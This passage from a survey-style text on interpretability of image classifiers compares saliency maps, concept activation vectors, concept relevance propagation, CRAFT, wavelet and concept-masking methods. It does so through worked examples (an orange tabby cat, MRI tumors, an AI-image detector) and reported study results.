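Kim and colleagues judged saliency maps against a network's known reasoning instead of the object people expect to see highlighted. Their images are 64 pixels wide and can contain a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. They labeled the images by a rule and trained a network until it followed the rule almost perfectly on new images with every permitted combination of objects. In the simple settings the label depended on one object, for example on whether the large box was present, and in the complex settings it depended on several. One complex rule set the label to 1 if both boxes were present and 0 otherwise.

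They mainly measured the share of the total score on the relevant objects and counted a method as successful if this share exceeded 50%. They preferred shares to IoU because IoU discards information. In their example, a map gives every pixel of the relevant object a score of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. IoU uses only the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the relevant object contains, so it is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one. The shares are 75% and 24%, which shows that the map also highlights the irrelevant object.

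Most methods succeeded on average with simple rules, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. The share of the saliency map on the relevant object fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same. All methods did worse with complex rules. Only one LRP variant, on one of the five complex rules, succeeded for every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects. The drop also occurred in AlexNet and VGG16, and using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the results worse.

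The maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule. In some, the large box looked most important even though the network used only the letter. A viewer could not have worked out the rule from such maps.

These failures are errors of the attribution methods, since the letter and the boxes were in different places and an accurate map could have highlighted one without the other. However, Kim and colleagues verified the networks' answers, while the maps explain a score. An irrelevant letter could change the score a little without changing the answer, and some attribution to it would then be correct. Such a small effect is unlikely to explain maps in which the irrelevant object dominates.

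### Overlap scores in recent studies

Overlap and reliance can diverge outside simulations, as Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumor apart on 3,064 MRI images. They compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards the network if its Grad-CAM map moves with the image during flipping or cropping.

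| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel on the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map on the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows list measures of how the network's output changes as the researchers restore or remove areas in order of heatmap score. One measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The maps overlapped more with the tumor, but this was not evidence that they showed more accurately what the network used.

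A saliency map can also be correct when it overlaps little with the tumor. For pituitary tumors, both networks were more than 94% accurate, although the map's highest point was on the tumor in less than 13% of cases. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumor type in this data set can be predicted from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. A map that highlights areas outside the tumor may therefore reveal a shortcut, but an overlap score would count it as a failure.

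*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffuse cue that nobody had planted. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish real product-review photographs from AI-generated ones, and it achieved a precision-recall score of 0.9999 out of 1 on new images. But the real photographs were in one file format and the generated ones in another, and compression leaves traces across the whole image. When the researchers converted the generated test images to the format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254, which exposed the shortcut without a heatmap.

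After repairing the detector, they tested each heatmap by deleting the areas it highlighted and comparing the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 did better than random on photographs with a local AI edit, but only 8 did on fully generated images, where the evidence has no compact location. No variant of Grad-CAM did better than random on either kind of image.

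They also measured how much the maps overlapped with the edited areas. The best map only matched the score of a blob drawn in the center of the picture without using the detector. The blob failed the deletion test on both kinds of image, and on the generated photographs it did worse than a random map.

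## Explanations that identify a property as well as a place

Several kinds of explanation aim to identify what a network responds to in the highlighted area. A photograph of an orange tabby cat is a simple test. The orange, the stripes and the outline all belong to the same part of the image, so an explanation must score each one separately to distinguish them. Each score must also reflect only that property, not another that usually occurs with it.

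### Properties defined by example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which can test, for example, whether stripes matter for "zebra". The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect example images of the property, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the values there, called activations.
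3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to its boundary and points toward the striped examples.
4. For each image of the class, compute how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of $v$.
5. Report the share of images for which the score rises.

Let $f(x)$ be the activations for image $x$, $h$ the rest of the network up to the class score, and $X_k$ the images of class $k$. Then

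$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{concept score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the derivatives of the "zebra" score are 0.3 and −0.1, and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S$ is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, so more stripes would raise the "zebra" score for this image. If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the concept score is 0.9. Only the sign of $S$ counts, so the concept score would still be 0.9 if every $S$ were a hundred times smaller.

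Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its score differs consistently from 0.5. In one layer, dots seemed important for zebras but failed this test. In the layers that passed, stripes were the most important of the patterns tested.

Because these scores don't depend on location, they can in principle separate properties that share the same pixels. For the tabby, a user could collect orange objects of many shapes, striped surfaces of many colors, and plain silhouettes of cats. But a vector captures whatever its examples have in common. If the striped examples are mostly tigers and zebras, it may also encode four legs and a tail. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which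 may relate to the suits CEOs wear.

A relative vector reduces this problem. It comes from a classifier trained to separate two related sets of examples, such as stripes and dots. If the sets were striped orange fur and plain orange fur, color would contribute little to the vector. But some properties remain difficult even when the user names them correctly, as the weak results for blur showed.

Kim and colleagues also compared concept scores with heatmaps on networks whose behavior they could check. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of captions replaced by random words. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it used the picture or the caption. All four networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept scores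 closely matched these results.

Fifty online workers then tried to identify the more important cue from heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. For cabs, workers who saw heatmaps from the network trained with correct captions rated the caption as more important, although the network relied more on the picture.

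The captions had their own place in the image, so viewers should have been able to answer this question from heatmaps. The experiment shows that even a difference in location may not be clear to viewers, though it doesn't compare texture with shape.

### Properties found inside the network

Concept activation vectors can test only properties that someone has thought of. Concept relevance propagation instead starts from the network's channels. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the class score back through the network and normally adds up the contributions of all channels in one heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues keep only the share that passes through a chosen channel, which gives a separate heatmap for that channel. The scores in that heatmap add up to the channel's contribution.

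Suppose the class score for the tabby is 10, with 6 coming from a channel for stripes, 3 from one for orange and 1 from one for ears. The ordinary heatmap shows the total over the cat. Separate maps for stripes and orange can cover the same pixels, but their totals of 6 and 3 show that stripes mattered more.

The channels aren't labelled with properties such as "stripes". To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of images for those in which the channel contributed most to the score for a class, and show the relevant parts of those images. They select images by contribution rather than activation because a channel can be very active without affecting the answer.

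Bird photographs show why an explanation needs to identify a property as well as a place. Ordinary heatmaps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. For the northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap couldn't show whether the color or the shape of the eye and red stripe mattered. The example images for one important channel were all red, and those for another showed only black or brown eyes. The bird's dotted plumage contributed most.

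This suggests that color was important, but the red examples may also have had a similar size or shape. Achtibat and colleagues call the channel "red spot" and acknowledge that such names reflect their subjective understanding of the examples. Recoloring the stripe on the bird's head would test the interpretation directly.

Their clearest example of a plausible but uninformative heatmap comes from a network that estimates people's ages. For three portraits, the heatmaps all focused on the eyes, a sensible place to look for signs of age. The separate channels gave different reasons for the three answers:

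| Predicted age | Features identified around the eyes |
|---|---|
| 3–7 | Large irises and round eyes |
| 25–32 | More of the white of the eye, and more visible eyebrows |
| 60 or over | Heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs |

The first answer depended on local shape, while the wrinkles in the third are closer to texture. The ordinary heatmaps could not show this difference.

A single channel can also combine several properties. Achtibat and colleagues found one in a VGG-16 that they called "animal on branch". They traced its contribution further back to channels for horizontal wood, brown knobby surfaces and colorful feathers. The first channel's score alone therefore could not separate color from texture or from the arrangement of the bird and the branch.

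Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for useful combinations of channels instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the answer is correct.
2. Cut crops from these images and record the activations of each crop, averaged over its positions. This gives a table $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each channel.
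3. Approximate $A$ by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2$$

4. Measure how strongly each concept affects the output.
5. Show the user the crops that contain most of each concept, along with a heatmap for each concept.

Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply these amounts by random numbers $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and observe the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were fixed:

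$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_j,\; j \neq i)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". This suggests that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

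CRAFT can separate two properties only if they vary independently in the crops. Suppose one channel measures stripes and another measures orange, and three crops have the values (2, 2), (1, 1) and (3, 3). A single concept, (1, 1), reproduces all three exactly, but its importance would not show whether the network needed the stripes or the color. Photographs of orange tabbies alone are not enough to separate the two, however good the factorization is. Adding a gray tabby with the values (2, 0) would require a second concept.

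Global shape is harder still, because a crop often shows only part of an animal. The resulting concepts are more likely to describe fur, color or an ear than the whole outline.

If a concept is unclear, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeat the factorization at an earlier layer. They tested the results by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. The 37 people without expertise were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the more specific ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The crops for a concept therefore looked alike to people. But if the crops were all orange and striped, people could find the odd one out without knowing which property the network used.

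### Whether the added information helps people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, report the experiment with huskies, leaves and foxes that Fel later discussed in terms of "where" and "what". They measured the usefulness of an explanation by comparing how well people could predict the network's answers after training with and without it:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

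A value of 1 means no benefit. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people could not do well just by naming the animal.

A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without the network. The utility of these maps was 0.95 for the huskies, 1.02 for the leaves and 0.94 for the foxes. The benefit of real heatmaps on the first two tasks therefore did not come only from giving people something extra to look at.

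The best method depended on the task. The plain input gradient was among the least useful for the huskies, with a utility of 1.06, but among the best for the leaves, with 1.13. Colin and colleagues also examined whether some maps were too complex, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image files. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but complexity didn't explain the failure on the foxes.

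Fel and colleagues gave people CRAFT explanations in the same three tasks:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT concepts without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For the huskies, people with the full CRAFT explanation predicted 95.5% of the answers correctly in the last round, about 11 percentage points more than with Grad-CAM. For the leaves, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of the best heatmaps overall, but SmoothGrad did slightly better in the last round (86.3% against 85.5%). For the foxes, people with CRAFT predicted 49.4% of the answers correctly in the last round, which is about chance level and lower than the score of people without any explanation.

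CRAFT helped on the two tasks where heatmaps had already helped, but not on the task whose results had suggested that people needed more information. This may be because crops of similar fur are hard to tell apart even when an explanation presents them as separate concepts. People may need a description of the difference, or a pair of images that differ only in that respect.

Such image pairs might not be enough either. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a network. Neither concept-based explanations nor counterfactual ones, which show how an image would have to change for the network to answer differently, helped more than having no explanation.

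### Separating details by size

Wavelet methods don't require finding or naming concepts, because they divide every image into details of fixed sizes. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* describes a version that hides groups of wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the image from the rest and measures the effect on the network's output. With the recommended settings, this method divides the coefficients into 784 groups and runs the network 6,288 times for each photograph.

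The simplest wavelet replaces two neighboring pixel values $a$ and $b$ with their average and half their difference. This is enough to show what such methods can separate on the cat:

| Place | Pixel values | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain part of the coat | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Edge of a stripe | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Outline against a darker wall | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

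The first two rows have the same average, so the difference separates the stripe from the coat's overall brightness. But the stripe and the outline have the same difference, so a high score for fine detail could come from either, unless its position or the scores for coarser detail help tell them apart. Narrow stripes average out at coarser scales, while the outline of a large animal remains visible.

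The method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* hides the same coefficients in the red, green and blue channels, so it can't show whether the network depends on the orange color itself or only on the pattern of light and dark. The uniform color of a coat is also recorded in the coarse averages rather than the differences, and those averages describe the cat's rough shape as well.

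These limits matter less when sizes in pixels correspond to known physical sizes. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a network's response to a solar panel in an aerial image depended on details of three sizes, while a swimming pool mattered only at a scale of 4 to 8 pixels. In one set of images, details of 1 to 2 pixels correspond to objects 10 to 20 centimeters across. An engineer can use this to judge which physical details the network needs and whether a blurrier photograph would still show them.

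Kasmi and colleagues also added up the scores for each size to compare networks. Across 1,000 explanations of ImageNet photographs, they found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine details than three adversarially trained ones. This agrees with Zhang and Zhu's results, but it is weaker evidence than their altered images because fine details include sharp contours as well as texture.

### Hiding or changing a named property

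Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, let users name a property in words. The method hides that property in a set of images and measures the effect:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, converts a phrase such as "a photo of orange fur" into a vector.
2. The program finds the 50 images in a collection that best match the vector.
3. It divides each image into patches and selects those whose similarity to the vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.
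4. It replaces the selected patches and subtracts the network's output for the altered image from its output for the original.

If $m$ is 1 in the selected patches and 0 elsewhere, the altered image and the resulting score are

$$\tilde x = m \odot \mathrm{fill}(x) + (1-m) \odot x, \qquad \text{score} = M(x) - M(\tilde x)$$

where $M$ is the output of the network and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. For an overall score, the program averages these values and divides by their standard deviation, which lowers the ranking of concepts with inconsistent effects.

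The method works well in principle for an object with its own place in the image. For example, Tokas and colleagues used it to study gender bias in ten image-captioning models. In nine of them, a necktie was among the 20 objects that most increased the use of masculine words.

The orange coat is more difficult, because hiding it can remove other cues as well. The program has seven ways to fill the selected patches:

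| Fill | Color of the coat | Stripes | Contours in the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or a standard gray-brown | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Noise, or noise followed by blur | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Blur | Mostly kept | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Opposite hue | Changed | Kept | Kept |

Most of these fills hide the orange but also remove eyes, ears and other local shapes from the selected patches, so a drop in the "cat" score would not show that the network needed the color. The outline of the whole cat may partly survive, since a flat fill over the entire animal would leave a rough silhouette.

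Only the hue shift isolates color. But the program chooses the fill automatically, by comparing the resulting change in SigLIP's representation of the image to the concept's vector. Black patches also remove orange, so the program may not choose the hue shift. A user who wants to test color should select the hue shift in advance.

Even the hue shift can't test every color. It leaves black, white and gray unchanged because they have no hue, so it would miss the gray-cube shortcut that Stammer and colleagues' attribute-based model could identify.

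The way the program selects patches causes another problem when a property fills a large object. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and those with orange fur have a similarity of 1 while the others have 0. If the cat covers 30 patches, the mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.99, so the program selects the whole cat. If the cat covers 40 patches, the threshold rises to 1.13 and the program selects nothing. In real images the similarities vary, so the program would probably select the most typical patches and leave much of the coat visible.

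Tokas and colleagues compared their scores with reference values for concepts in photographs of faces. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.62 for three networks, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for concept activation vectors. However, they computed the reference values by blacking out the region that contained each concept. For "blond hair", this removes the color, texture and shape of the hair together. A method can therefore agree with the reference values without separating these properties.

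A second test addressed the concern that the method's similarity to the reference values could favor it. A colored block was added to a growing share of the training images, so that networks could rely less on the real content. As this reliance fell, so did the average size of the method's scores for real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. This is more independent evidence than the first test gave that the scores reflect what a network uses. But the block had its own fixed place, so the test doesn't show that the method can separate properties on the same object.

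Tokas and colleagues state that their method works only for concepts with spatial meaning, and give lighting as an example of one that can't be masked. A generated counterfactual image changes the property instead of masking it. An image generator could turn the orange coat gray while preserving the stripes and the outline, and the change in the class score would then measure the effect of color. It could also remove the stripes or alter the ears. This approach can separate properties on the same object, provided that the generator changes only one of them.

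That condition is hard to guarantee. A generator trained on photographs in which orange cats usually have stripes might also remove the stripes when asked for a gray cat, so the viewer must compare the two images for unintended changes. The result also depends on which property someone chooses to change. A program can instead search for changes that affect the output, but someone then has to interpret what it finds.

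### Checking what a concept stands for

Even a precise score can be misleading if the example images behind it are mislabeled. Tokas and colleagues inspected a widely used collection of example images for 170 concepts and excluded 27 concepts because many of the labels were wrong. The excluded concepts included "eye", "beak" and "mouth", which are local shapes that someone might want to compare with fur or feathers. A concept activation vector trained on such examples might not represent the concept it is named after.

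*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* tests concepts that an algorithm found without labels by showing them to the network again. The researchers extracted six concepts for each ImageNet class, found a matching crop for each concept and stacked the six crops into one picture. If the concepts captured what the network needed to recognize the class, it should assign the picture to that class.

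To make the test harder, they took crops only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. A ResNet-50 still gave the intended answer for 71% of the 1,000 classes. For example, it answered "basketball" for a combination of crops from images it had labeled as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the intended answer for only 43% of classes, so its concepts were either less complete or more dependent on the arrangement of the parts.

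The explanations for similar classes could still be too general. The six crops for "Alaskan malamute" looked much like those for "Siberian husky", and the network gave the combined picture only a 14% probability of being a malamute. When the researchers instead extracted concepts that distinguished the two breeds, the probability rose to 50%.

As with BagNets, a few local pieces were often enough for the network to classify an image. But each piece in the main test was 74 pixels wide and could contain color, texture and small parts together. Converting the combined pictures to greyscale, or smoothing their surfaces, would help show which of these properties the network needed.
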